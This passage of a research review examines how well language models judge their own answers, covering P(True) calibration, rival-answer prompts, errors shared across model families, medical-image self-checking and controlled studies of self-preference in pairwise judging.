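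The other sign came from having models of different sizes judge one another's samples. Samples from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong for judges of every size, so even the smallest model classified its own samples better than the largest model's. The difficulty depended on how capable the answering model was, not on whether the judge was looking at its own work. A strong model's errors are harder to spot because they have to be plausible enough for the model to produce them instead of the right answer, whereas a weak model's errors are often crude. Larger models were also better judges, including of their own samples. These comparisons used AUROC, so they would not detect a model raising its scores for all its own samples equally.

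Putting 20 worked examples from the same task in the prompt improved calibration but improved AUROC much less. This suggests that the model already ranked better answers above worse ones but set its probabilities at the wrong overall level. Examples marked true or false show roughly how often such answers are right, which is much the same information a prior supplies in Smith and Winkler's remedy.

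### Why rival answers should help

In one prompt, Kadavath and colleagues gave the model the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" and listed five of its own samples as brainstormed ideas: "James Monroe", "Thomas Jefferson", "John Adams", "Thomas Jefferson" and "George Washington". They then asked it whether "James Monroe" was true or false.

Showing the judge several sampled answers together should reduce selection effects for two reasons. First, a judge that sees only "James Monroe" may find it plausible without considering other candidates. If it also sees "Jefferson", any probability it gives to Jefferson can't also go to Monroe, because only one of them can be right. Second, the list shows how much the samples vary. If five samples contain four different names, the model probably doesn't know the answer well, and any one sample could easily be wrong.

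But seeing the rivals doesn't remove the noise from the estimates. In the four-option example, the estimates already add up to 1, so a judge that compared all four options using the same estimates would still give the top one 0.40. And if the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, the list may repeat that answer five times and make it look better supported.

In the 2022 experiments, the extra samples clearly improved self-evaluation on the short-answer tasks (trivia, arithmetic and sentence completion). They helped less with programs and worked solutions to math problems. Two long answers can differ in many details and both be right, so variation among them is harder to interpret. Combining the five samples with the 20 examples gave the best Brier score on every task. On programs and math problems, though, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 seemed to be right more often with the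 handwritten prompt than with the 20 examples.

### Later tests with rival answers

Later experiments only partly confirm the benefit. The closest repetition, *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), measured the P(True) of nine instruction-tuned models with and without a list of candidate answers in the prompt. On questions with a single right answer, the list raised the average P(True) of all nine. Llama-3.1-70B's average rose from 0.79 to 0.88, although only 48% of its answers were right, so its overconfidence grew from 31 to 40 percentage points. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.64 to 0.80 and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.64 to 0.82.

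The experiment doesn't show why this happened. Perhaps the lists seemed to confirm the model's answer because they often repeated it. The design also differed from the one Kadavath and colleagues used in 2022. The model reached the judged answer by taking the most probable token at each step, whereas the earlier study used a randomly sampled answer. Selection has a stronger effect on a top choice than on a random sample. The later prompts also contained no worked examples to set the level of the probabilities.

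The list made little difference to how well P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues read P(True) from token probabilities and reported its AUROC for six models, where the changes ranged from a drop of 0.016 to a gain of 0.031. When the same six models stated their confidence as a number, the list raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 in four of them and left the other two almost unchanged. Seeing other candidates can thus help a model rank its answers without lowering its confidence in them.

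Kapikiran and colleagues also found mixed effects on ranking when they added the other three candidates to the judging prompt. GPT-4.1's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.58 on academic questions, but fell from 0.65 to 0.63 on TruthfulQA and from 0.59 to 0.56 on medical questions. Ministral-3-3B's AUROC rose on two tests and stayed level on the third. Adding "none of the above" to a list of candidates and using its probability as a sign of doubt improved ranking more reliably, raising the AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons. This option lets a model indicate that even its favorite among its own four answers may be wrong.

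Another approach is to have the model list several guesses and give each one a probability. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) extends this to every answer the model can name, with "none of the above" covering the rest. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reviews earlier work in which the results of such methods vary by task. When GPT-4 gave four guesses instead of one, its calibration error fell on science questions and TruthfulQA but rose on trivia. Distributions over all the answers improved calibration on several tests with a limited set of answers, but worsened it for a small Qwen model on olympiad problems.

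### Judging the rivals one at a time

Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that showing a model all the candidate answers together hides part of its overconfidence. The model can make the probabilities add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, whatever it would have given each answer alone. They therefore ask about each candidate separately. A model that doesn't know when someone was born may give a 60% probability to 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. The person can't have been born in both years, so the total of 120% shows that the probabilities are too high. Dividing each by the total gives 50%.

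The full method divides only when the total exceeds 1, and it uses a second, smaller model to avoid counting the same answer twice. In a test with Qwen3-8B, the totals were higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly. The table compares the expected calibration error of three methods, where lower is better:

| Model and test | P(True) for one answer | Several guesses listed together | Rivals judged separately, then divided by the total |
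|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.338 | 0.164 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.535 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.341 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 | 0.538 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.189 | 0.146 | 0.168 |
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.254 | 0.218 |

Listing the guesses together reduced the error in three models and increased it in the other three. Judging each guess separately and dividing its score by the total reduced the error in all six. The columns are not fully comparable, because the listed guesses came with stated percentages while the other two methods used token probabilities. But separate judging also did better when Wang and Stengel-Eskin used stated percentages and the same candidates for both methods. Its error was 0.213 for GPT-4.1 and 0.208 for Gemini, compared with 0.338 and 0.535 for listing the guesses together.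 Both models date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

Dividing by the total corrects for leniency toward all plausible answers, but not for an error that favors one answer over its rivals. In the four-option example, the total is already 1, so the top estimate would stay at 0.40. The large improvements therefore suggest that much of these models' overconfidence comes from general leniency rather than selection. But the rivals in this experiment were also answers the model was likely to produce, so the improvements don't show that it would be equally lenient toward answers from elsewhere.

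## Checking an answer with the knowledge that produced it

A model that gets a question wrong because of a false belief will usually still hold that belief when it checks the answer, and so miss the error. Suppose a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It answers "Sydney", and when a user asks whether that is correct, it says yes. It would say yes to the same answer from anyone else, so the mistake doesn't show that it favors its own answers.

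Errors caused by a gap in a model's knowledge are more persistent than those behind the selection effect, because the gap is still there when the model judges its answer. The selection effect comes from random noise in the model's estimates, which may be different the second time.

Error sharing alone can produce a large own-error gap. Suppose a judge checks each answer by solving the question again and accepts the answer if the two match. The judge originally got 30 of 100 questions wrong, and on a second attempt it repeats its wrong answer to 24 of them, so it accepts 80% of its own errors. Another model also got 30 questions wrong. The judge gives the same wrong answer as that model to 9 of them, so it accepts 30% of the other model's errors. The own-error gap is 50 points, even though the judge is given no information about who wrote each answer.

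This judge also accepts its own right answers more often than the other model's. It accepts nearly all of its own because it usually solves those questions correctly again, but it rejects the other model's right answer to any question it gets wrong itself. Errors shared by the judge and the answering model can therefore look like a general preference for the judge's own answers.

Some evidence suggests that models judge answers less well when they couldn't have done the work themselves. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model compared two responses by a smaller model, one written with user feedback and one without. The large model preferred the response written with feedback 87.7% of the time on requests where it could improve a flawed response unaided, but only 72.2% of the time on requests where an improvement required feedback. The smaller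 model wrote both responses, so authorship can't explain the difference, though the second group of requests may simply be harder to judge.

### When checking is easier than solving

Some answers can be checked by a different method from the one that produced them. Solving x³ + x = 68 takes algebra or trial and error, but checking x = 4 only takes computing 4³ + 4. A model that wrongly proposed x = 3 would get 30 and could reject the answer. It might make an arithmetic error, but that error would have little to do with the original mistake. In contrast, the only way to check a person's birth year from memory is to recall the year again.

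*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine tests. Relative to how well the models solved each kind of problem, they were better at checking answers to Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than answers that depended on factual or specialist knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku takes far fewer steps than filling one in, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it.

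Models also have some ability to check their own work in advanced mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked each step as right or wrong in solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent open-ended problems. When these models judged the steps of their own solutions, they were nearly always more accurate than a judge that approved every step would have been, so the steps they rejected were more often wrong than right. Weaker judges approved almost every step, and models that were better at solving such problems were generally better judges.

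*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions and programming. Making the same mistakes in both roles can't fully explain this. If a question has one right answer, a judge could solve it from scratch and compare the results. Its verdict would be right whenever its own solution was right, and sometimes when it wasn't, so it should be at least as accurate at judging as at solving. Models that do worse than this probably don't work through the whole problem or are influenced by the proposed answer.

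### Medical images

Checking an answer about a medical image usually means repeating the work that produced it. To check whether a scan shows fluid in the left lung, a model has to look for the fluid again. Jin and colleagues tested six small open-weight models, three of them specialized in medicine, on five sets of medical image questions. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a fresh context that included the image. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Across right and wrong answers together, 48.5% of their verdicts were mistaken, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing. Medicine may be an unusually hard case, since in a smaller comparison the share of wrong answers accepted was 22 to 34 percentage points higher for medical images than for general ones.

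The models were also more likely to accept their own errors than one another's. In Jin and colleagues' regression, described earlier, the adjusted odds of accepting an error were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the judge had made it.

A further test examined whether this leniency is specific to errors. It used 1,200 answers, half of them right and half wrong, and measured how much more often each judge accepted its own answers than those of the other models:

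| Judge | Odds ratio for own errors (main test) | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 points | 4.8 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 points | 12.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 points | 13.1 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 points | 8.1 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 points | 10.0 points |
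| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 points | 14.0 points |

The average advantage was 17.6 points for wrong answers and 10.5 points for right ones. The 7.1-point difference is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). Jin and colleagues conclude that general self-preference can't fully explain models' leniency toward their own errors.

The results for individual models are less convincing. Gemma accounts for much of the average difference, which falls to about 3 points without it. MedGemma has by far the highest odds ratio in the main test, yet here it favors its right answers as much as its wrong ones. Judges also accept most right answers regardless of which model wrote them, which leaves less room for a gap in percentage points. Odds ratios are less affected by this, and by that measure four of the six models favor their right answers slightly more than their wrong ones.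 None of the six differences is significant after correction for multiple tests.

A model's preference for its own right answers isn't evidence against error sharing, because the hypothetical judge that solves every question again also shows this preference. The test makes it unlikely that the models rate all their own answers higher by the same amount, but it can't distinguish shared knowledge from a preference for familiar wording.

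### Solving the question again

More direct evidence comes from tests in which the models answered again without seeing their first answer. For questions they had got wrong, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. In a stricter breakdown of 1,503 such cases, the models repeated the error in 76%, gave another wrong or unclear answer in 16% and found the right answer in 8%. The procedure may account for some of the repetition, because in at least one of these tests Jin and colleagues had the models always pick the most probable token, which tends to make a model repeat its answer.

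Hiding the answer did not make the models stricter. When the researchers counted an answer as accepted if it matched the model's fresh solution, the false acceptance rate rose to about 90%. Judging with the answer in view therefore caught some errors that solving the question again would have repeated. But these judgments didn't depend closely on the image. After the researchers replaced each image with a similar one, the models still accepted 74% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 80% of the right ones.

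Accepting a wrong answer does more harm when the verdict guides the next attempt. In a loop of up to five turns, a model answered a question, judged its answer in a fresh context, and then answered again after seeing the verdict and its explanation. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted as correct, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. Average accuracy across all questions fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

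### Testing one visible difference

If a judge lacks the knowledge to catch an error, supplying the missing information should help. Jin and colleagues tested this with simple questions about whether the center of a labeled region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Five models judged proposed answers, and without help they were correct in 48% of cases. Their accuracy was 44% when they were given the region's position on the irrelevant axis, such as its horizontal position for an up-or-down question. It rose to 57% when they were given the position that settled the question, so even then they often failed to use the information.

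The repair they propose, called MirageCheck, makes the model gather such information itself. It rechecks only answers the judge has already accepted. Suppose the accepted answer says that a shadow is in the left lung:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing that answer, and this time says the right lung. It then turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side the shadow is on.
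2. In a fresh context, the model sees only the image and this question, and records what it observes.
3. The model receives the recorded observation and both answers in random order, without knowing which one came first, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The original acceptance stands only if the model picks the original answer.

The procedure uses the second answer only to identify what to look for, not as a vote against the first. It lowered the false acceptance rate from 71.0% to 44.8%, averaged over the six models. The best existing method, in which the model describes the image before it sees the proposed answer, lowered it to 59.4%. A separate breakdown by dataset shows a larger improvement, to 39.5%.

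Part of this comes from rejecting more answers of every kind. The share of right answers rejected, calculated from the same model averages, rose from about 19% to 36%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose from 55.2% to 59.8%. Stricter judging alone would not have raised it. On one dataset, changing the same number of acceptances to rejections at random lowered it. MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, but using nine calls for a majority vote among ordinary judgments didn't bring the same benefit.

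In the five-turn loop, MirageCheck kept average accuracy at 41.3%, almost exactly its starting level. It stopped false acceptances from making the answers worse, but it didn't give the models the knowledge needed to improve those answers.

### Riddles and proofs

Some of the most extreme self-judgments come from riddles. Abhinav P M, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *The Riddle of Reflection*, gave five models 96 traditional riddles in each of seven Indian languages, with seven different prompts. Each model then saw the riddle with its own answer and had to say in one word, "Yes" or "No", whether the answer was correct. The overconfidence in the last column is calculated from the other three:

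| Model | Riddles solved | Right answers confirmed | Wrong answers rejected | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 100% | 4.34% | 58 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% | 99.6% | 7.7% | 68 points |
| Mistral-Saba | 18.2% | 86.3% | 43.6% | 44 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.1% | 96.6% | 10.4% | 76 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0% | 95.7% | 42.1% | 52 points |

Abhinav P M and colleagues conclude that better solvers are worse at recognizing their own mistakes. They tested only five models, which is few for such a claim. Llama 4 Maverick also doesn't fit the pattern, since it solved fewer riddles than Mistral-Saba and rejected far fewer of its own errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the worst at rejecting its wrong answers but not the most overconfident, because more of its answers were right.

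The models judged only their own answers, so the study can't show whether they would have treated other models' errors differently. They also gave one-word verdicts, which left no visible room to work through the clues. Riddles are also hard to mark because more than one answer can fit. One describes a place with roads but no cars, forests but no trees and cities but no houses. The expected answer is a map, but an atlas fits the clues just as well. If the marking counted such answers as wrong, some of the models' "false" acceptances were reasonable.

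In *Hard2Verify*, the same Gemini model judged individual steps of mathematical proofs with a balanced accuracy of 83%, compared with 52% on the riddles. Both Gemini and GPT-5 caught errors least often in Gemini's solutions, which suggests that those errors were hard for any judge to spot, rather than that Gemini favored its own work. Testing Gemini only on its own solutions would not have revealed this.

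### Judges from the same family and from other families

If shared knowledge gaps hide errors, a judge with different gaps should catch more of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to GPT-written clinical text containing errors that GPT models systematically miss.

Lu and colleagues had models judge their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. The judge reasoned in writing before giving its verdict. Among 21 models with post-training (the further training that follows text prediction), those that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of their own and their family's wrong solutions, but a slightly smaller share of other families' wrong solutions.

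Question difficulty could also explain the trend for models' own errors. A stronger model gets the easier questions right, so its remaining errors are on harder questions, where any judge would struggle. This affects the trend for other families less, because all the judges assessed a similar mix of solvers. Unlike Jin and colleagues, who gave every judge the same wrong answers, the study doesn't isolate authorship.

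Lu and colleagues measure a judge's practical value by considering a program that samples solutions until the judge accepts one. The gain is the accuracy of accepted solutions minus the accuracy of all solutions. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 54 of those and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 73% of the accepted solutions are right (54 of 74), compared with 60% of all solutions, so the gain is 13 percentage points.

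Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged those of other families. The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from judging themselves. One reason may be that they had already checked their solutions while writing them. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families. Strong solvers also have less room to improve, since a model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points.

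Judges also accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's solutions resembled their own, whether or not the two models came from the same family. Lu and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing numerical representations of the text, so the effect could come from shared errors or from similar phrasing. Three of the four families among the 21 models also have roots in Qwen, because the DeepSeek models tested are Qwen models retrained on DeepSeek's output. Using an unrelated judge might therefore help more than the study found.

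### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% that would be expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard with more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

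They then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This isolates the effect of shared errors, because the grading model never sees the other models' answers, so their authorship and wording can't affect the grades. In an invented example, the grading model is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 55 of those 80 and on 5 of the remaining 20. Both models fail the other 15, and they pick the same wrong option on 9 of them. The weaker model's score is 55 + 9 = 64, although only 60 of its answers are right. A stronger model is right on 75 of the 80 and 15 of the 20, and it matches the grading model's error on 3 of the 5 questions that both fail. Its score is 75 + 3 = 78, although 90 of its answers are right.

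| Model being graded | Answers that are right | Answers counted as right | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading model itself | 80 | 100 | +20 |
| Weaker model | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| Stronger model | 90 | 78 | −12 |

Kim and colleagues' results followed this pattern. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, sometimes by much more if they came from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it couldn't give credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong. A model that grades itself by its own answer key is the extreme case, since the key contains all the same errors.

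### What a judge from another family leaves unfixed

A judge from another model family will catch some errors peculiar to the model that answered, and its verdicts can't be influenced by that model's recognition of its own text. But models from different companies share many errors. With accuracy held constant, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 6.6 points more often on the second. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on the second. These effects are small next to the average agreement rates of 60% and 42%.

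More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that trend continues, outside judges will become less independent as models improve. Shared gaps in knowledge may not explain all of the agreement. A question can have one especially tempting wrong option, and a mistake in the answer key can cause accurate models to agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

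Similar problems appear when judges grade work against written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, and found that their errors were correlated. The errors remained correlated with more capable models from each vendor. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's high-confidence errors. The study could not determine whether the cause was similar training, unstated grading conventions or every judge reading the criteria too literally.

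An outside judge also has to be good enough for the task. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 came from a different company than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it approved most of their wrong steps because it approved almost everything. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against questions with known answers, since the size of the error depends on both.

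## Choosing between an own wrong answer and another model's right one

A model that judges only its own wrong answer may accept it because it has no better answer to compare it with. In a pairwise comparison, the model can also be shown the right answer, so preferring its own wrong one is a clearer error. Experiments on questions with known answers show that strong models often make this error. Researchers disagree about how much of it depends on which model wrote the answer.

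### Eleven judges and seven opponents

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested eleven models as judges, drawn from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The questions were 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 questions from MMLU and a set of Python programming tasks, so an answer key or a test program could show which answers were right.

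The judges weren't told who had written the answers. They saw each pair in both orders and each time gave a one-letter verdict, without written reasoning, for the better answer or a tie. If only one verdict named a winner, that answer won, and if the two verdicts named different winners, the result was a tie. For mathematics and MMLU, the judges were asked which answer was better, not which was correct.

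The self-preference ratio is the share of all pairs in which the judge picks its own answer. The other measures use only pairs in which exactly one answer is right. Let R be the number of these pairs in which the judge's answer is the right one, and W the number in which it is the wrong one. The judge picks its own answer in R_own and W_own of them, and it picks the opponent's right answer in W_other. Then:

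- judge accuracy = (R_own + W_other) ÷ (R + W)
- legitimate self-preference ratio = R_own ÷ (R_own + W_own)
- harmful self-preference propensity = W_own ÷ W

Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 80 of 100 such pairs and the opponent's is right in the other 20. The judge picks its own answer in 76 of the 80. In the other 20, it picks its own answer 15 times and the opponent's 5 times. Its accuracy is 81%, and 84% of its votes for itself (76 of 91) go to a right answer. But its harmful self-preference is 75%, because it picks its own wrong answer in 15 of the 20 pairs where the opponent is right.

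### Strong judges and their errors

Models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges. The correlation between answering accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.795 in mathematics, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 in programming. The more accurate models also chose their own answers more often, and most of these choices were correct. When only one answer in a pair was right and Qwen2.5-72B, the largest judge, chose its own, it was correct 97% of the time in mathematics, 84% on MMLU and 85% in programming.

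Weak opponents raise these averages considerably. Against GPT-4o, the strongest of the seven, Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were correct 87% of the time in mathematics but only 45% on MMLU and 40% in programming.

When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on MMLU. Across the eleven judges, more accurate models tended to choose their own answer more often in such cases, though the trend was weak in programming.

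The rate depends on the opponent here too. The 86% is an unweighted average of seven rates: 100% against each of five opponents, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. On MMLU, it was 100% against Llama-3.2-1B but only 21% against GPT-4o. A weak model that gets a hard question right may have guessed or explained its answer badly, and a judge could reasonably find a fluent wrong answer more convincing. If Qwen2.5-72B simply favored its own work, one would expect it to do so against GPT-4o as well.

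The published figures also don't fully match the definitions. Against Phi-3.5 in mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B has a legitimate ratio of 100%, which by the formulas means that it never picked its own wrong answer. But it also has a harmful self-preference of 100%, which means that it always did. The calculations may have treated ties differently, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

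Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, similarly found that more capable judges were more accurate overall, but that their accuracy fell further when their own answer was the wrong one. DeepSeek-V3 strongly tended to keep to its own mistaken reasoning. Weaker models often preferred another model's reasoning even when their own answer was correct.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

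All of these harmful cases are questions the judge has already failed, so it might have voted for a wrong answer whoever had written it. To test for this, Roytburg and colleagues use the control described earlier, which swaps in another model's wrong answer to the same question. For each question they calculate

excess = probability of a vote for the judge's own wrong answer − probability of a vote for the replacement

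If several other models also failed the question, they average over all available replacements. They use the judge's token probabilities, averaged over both orders. They then use a paired t-test to check whether the average excess is above zero.

Without a control, an average over both answer orders can look like self-preference. A judge that always picks the first answer will vote for its own answer in one of the two orders, or 50% of the time, even when that answer is worse. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to a chatbot, Qwen2.5-0.5B voted for its own worse answers with an average probability of 49.8%. This was 0.2 points lower than its average for the answers that replaced them in the control.

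Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with the control, including the two described above and one that used news summaries. They report that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference across 37,448 comparisons exceeded the control.

Roytburg and colleagues report this result differently in the abstract, where they write that 51% of earlier examples remain statistically significant and that these cover 89.6% of total self-preference. That would mean that most of the effect survives. In the body of the paper, they attribute the 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty, and the results support this. Their lay summary for the conference gives a third version, in which true self-preference is absent from 89.6% of reported instances.

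The figure matches the unweighted average of the percentage reductions across 50 combinations of judge and test, excluding the news summaries. A combination with 20 cases therefore seems to count as much as one with more than 2,000. Some reductions also exceed 100%. Llama-3.2-3B's votes for its own wrong answers on MMLU fell from 18.7% to an excess of −12.6 points, a reduction of 167%. The 10.4% is a rough average over very different judges, so it doesn't mean each has a small bias.

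### What survives

According to the reported significance tests, the excess is still above zero in 28 of 54 combinations of judge and test. The table includes some of both kinds. The rate for replacements is the rate of votes for the judge's own wrong answers minus the excess.

| Judge | Test | Vote for own wrong answers | Vote for replacements | Excess | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points | 58 |
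| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 points | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Programming | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 points | 45 |
| Gemma-2-27B | MMLU | 43.2% | 42.3% | +0.9 points | 123 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 points | 145 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 points | 50 |

For Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, nearly two-thirds of the measured effect disappears, leaving an excess of 23.3 points. That figure may still be too high, because a breakdown by opponent gives excesses from −2.2 to 24.5 points, with a simple average of about 12. The same judge shows no excess in mathematics.

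The strongest judges make few errors, so the most interesting cases are the rarest. Qwen2.5-72B's result in mathematics, 54.1%, comes from only 20 wrong answers. It is well below the 86% in the original study, partly because the rerun averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts and weights opponents unequally.

The most regular pattern is in the Qwen2.5 family on MMLU, where the excess grows with every step in size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and then 19.3 at 72 billion. This supports the earlier finding that larger models favor their own wrong answers more. But many of the replacements come from weaker models, so a large model's wrong answers may be better argued, which would explain part of the excess.

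### Whether the control removes too much

The control subtracts some genuine failures of self-judgment, because a judge with a false belief will also tend to vote for replacements that share it. Subtracting those votes makes sense for a researcher isolating the effect of authorship, but less sense for someone who needs the model to catch its own errors. Llama-3.3-70B favored its own wrong answers on MMLU with an average probability of 65.4%, which is a problem for that user even though the model would have given 42.1% to another model's wrong answers.

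The control could also hide an authorship effect if the judge favored text similar to its own. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by excluding replacements from the judge's model family, which barely changed the average.

They also tried two stricter ways of choosing replacements. One kept only those that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the other kept only those from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The results below are averages over mathematics, MMLU and programming:

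| Judge | All replacements | Same wrong answer | Closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 points | +13.5 points | +2.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 points | +11.8 points | +3.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 points | +7.9 points | +7.9 points |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that their findings hold under every strategy. For these three judges the excess stays positive, but its size varies greatly. Matching on accuracy lowers it in all three, which fits the suspicion that weaker replacements make the judges look more biased than they are. When the replacement gives the same wrong answer as the judge, the excess must come from something other than belief in that answer, such as the reasoning or the wording. The next section discusses this.

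Poorly matched replacements can also hide a bias, because the control matches answers on whether they lost to the opponent but not on how badly. When GPT-4 judged summaries of a set of news articles, it voted for its own losing summaries 47.2% of the time and for the replacements about 70% of the time, an excess of −22.8 points. GPT-4 may be hard on its own summaries, but the replacements came from newer models such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may still have been better than GPT-4's. This problem is smaller when an answer key determines which answers are wrong, but one wrong solution can still be much closer to correct than another.

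Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also worried that a strong judge's own failures are subtle and therefore hard to spot. In one check, they compared how each judge treated its own output with how it treated output only from models of similar quality. Self-preference weakened in some cases but never disappeared.

### Reasoning before the verdict

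A judge may detect its own mistake if it works through the question before voting. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this by having five of their judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Harmful self-preference fell for every judge on every test.

They then tested five models trained to produce long chains of reasoning, built on base models from the same families. These models wrote roughly 800 to 1,500 tokens per verdict in mathematics, compared with about 100 to 240 for the ordinary judges, and chose their own wrong answers even less often. In programming, the average rate was 52% without reasoning, 32% with ordinary reasoning and 11% with long reasoning. The 11% is not directly comparable with the other two figures, because the reasoning models judged their own answers, which differed from those of the ordinary judges.

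When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test of ordinary reasoning, they found mixed results. The table averages the five judges that both studies tested, giving the rate without reasoning and then the rate with it:

| Test | Original study: harmful self-preference | Rerun: vote for own wrong answers | Rerun: excess over the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% → 29% | 38% → 37% | 2.1 → 8.5 points |
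| MMLU | 66% → 54% | 56% → 60% | 12.8 → 2.7 points |
| Programming | 52% → 32% | 31% → 29% | 4.8 → 2.1 points |

The studies disagree about the effect of reasoning even before the control is applied. In the rerun, reasoning hardly changed how often judges voted for their own wrong answers, and on MMLU it raised the rate slightly. The way each study handles ties may partly explain the disagreement. If a judge switches its vote when the order of the answers changes, the original study records a tie, which doesn't count as the judge choosing itself. The rerun would average the same two votes to 50%. If reasoning makes judges less consistent, it would therefore lower the original measure without changing the rerun's.

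With reasoning, self-preference in excess of the control, the measure Roytburg and colleagues prefer, fell for all five judges on MMLU and in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and test overall. It rose mainly in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-14B went from −2.8 to +18.4 points. Roytburg and colleagues describe the benefits of reasoning as limited and inconsistent and mention a rise in self-preference on MMLU, but that rise is in the raw votes. The runs with and without reasoning also cover very different numbers of cases (591 and 58 for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU), so they don't reliably show what reasoning changes in any one judge.

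Other experiments give little reason to expect that reasoning will remove the preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins raised the reasoning effort of two commercial judges on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow instructions that a program can check. Self-preference didn't fall, and may have risen. Reasoning can plausibly help a judge find the right answer in mathematics or programming, where it can check the steps, without making it less biased toward its own answer when it doesn't find the right one.

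### Comparisons without an answer key

The results above concern truth, at least in mathematics, MMLU and programming, where answers were checked against answer keys. Several other designs instead measure whether a judge overrates the quality of its own answers. A judge may prefer a helpful response that contains a false claim to an accurate but thin one, so these designs give little direct evidence about the probability a model assigns to its answers being true.

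Chen, Wang and colleagues compare a judge with an outside panel, mostly in tests of helpfulness. One test uses TruthfulQA to compare answers on truthfulness, but they still check the judge against the panel's opinion rather than the facts. They conclude that larger models are less biased, which seems to contradict the results on harmful self-preference.

Much of the contradiction comes from the measure. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B on AlpacaEval, three Qwen2.5 judges have these results:

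| Judge | Own win rate minus panel's win rate | Excess over equally poor replacements |
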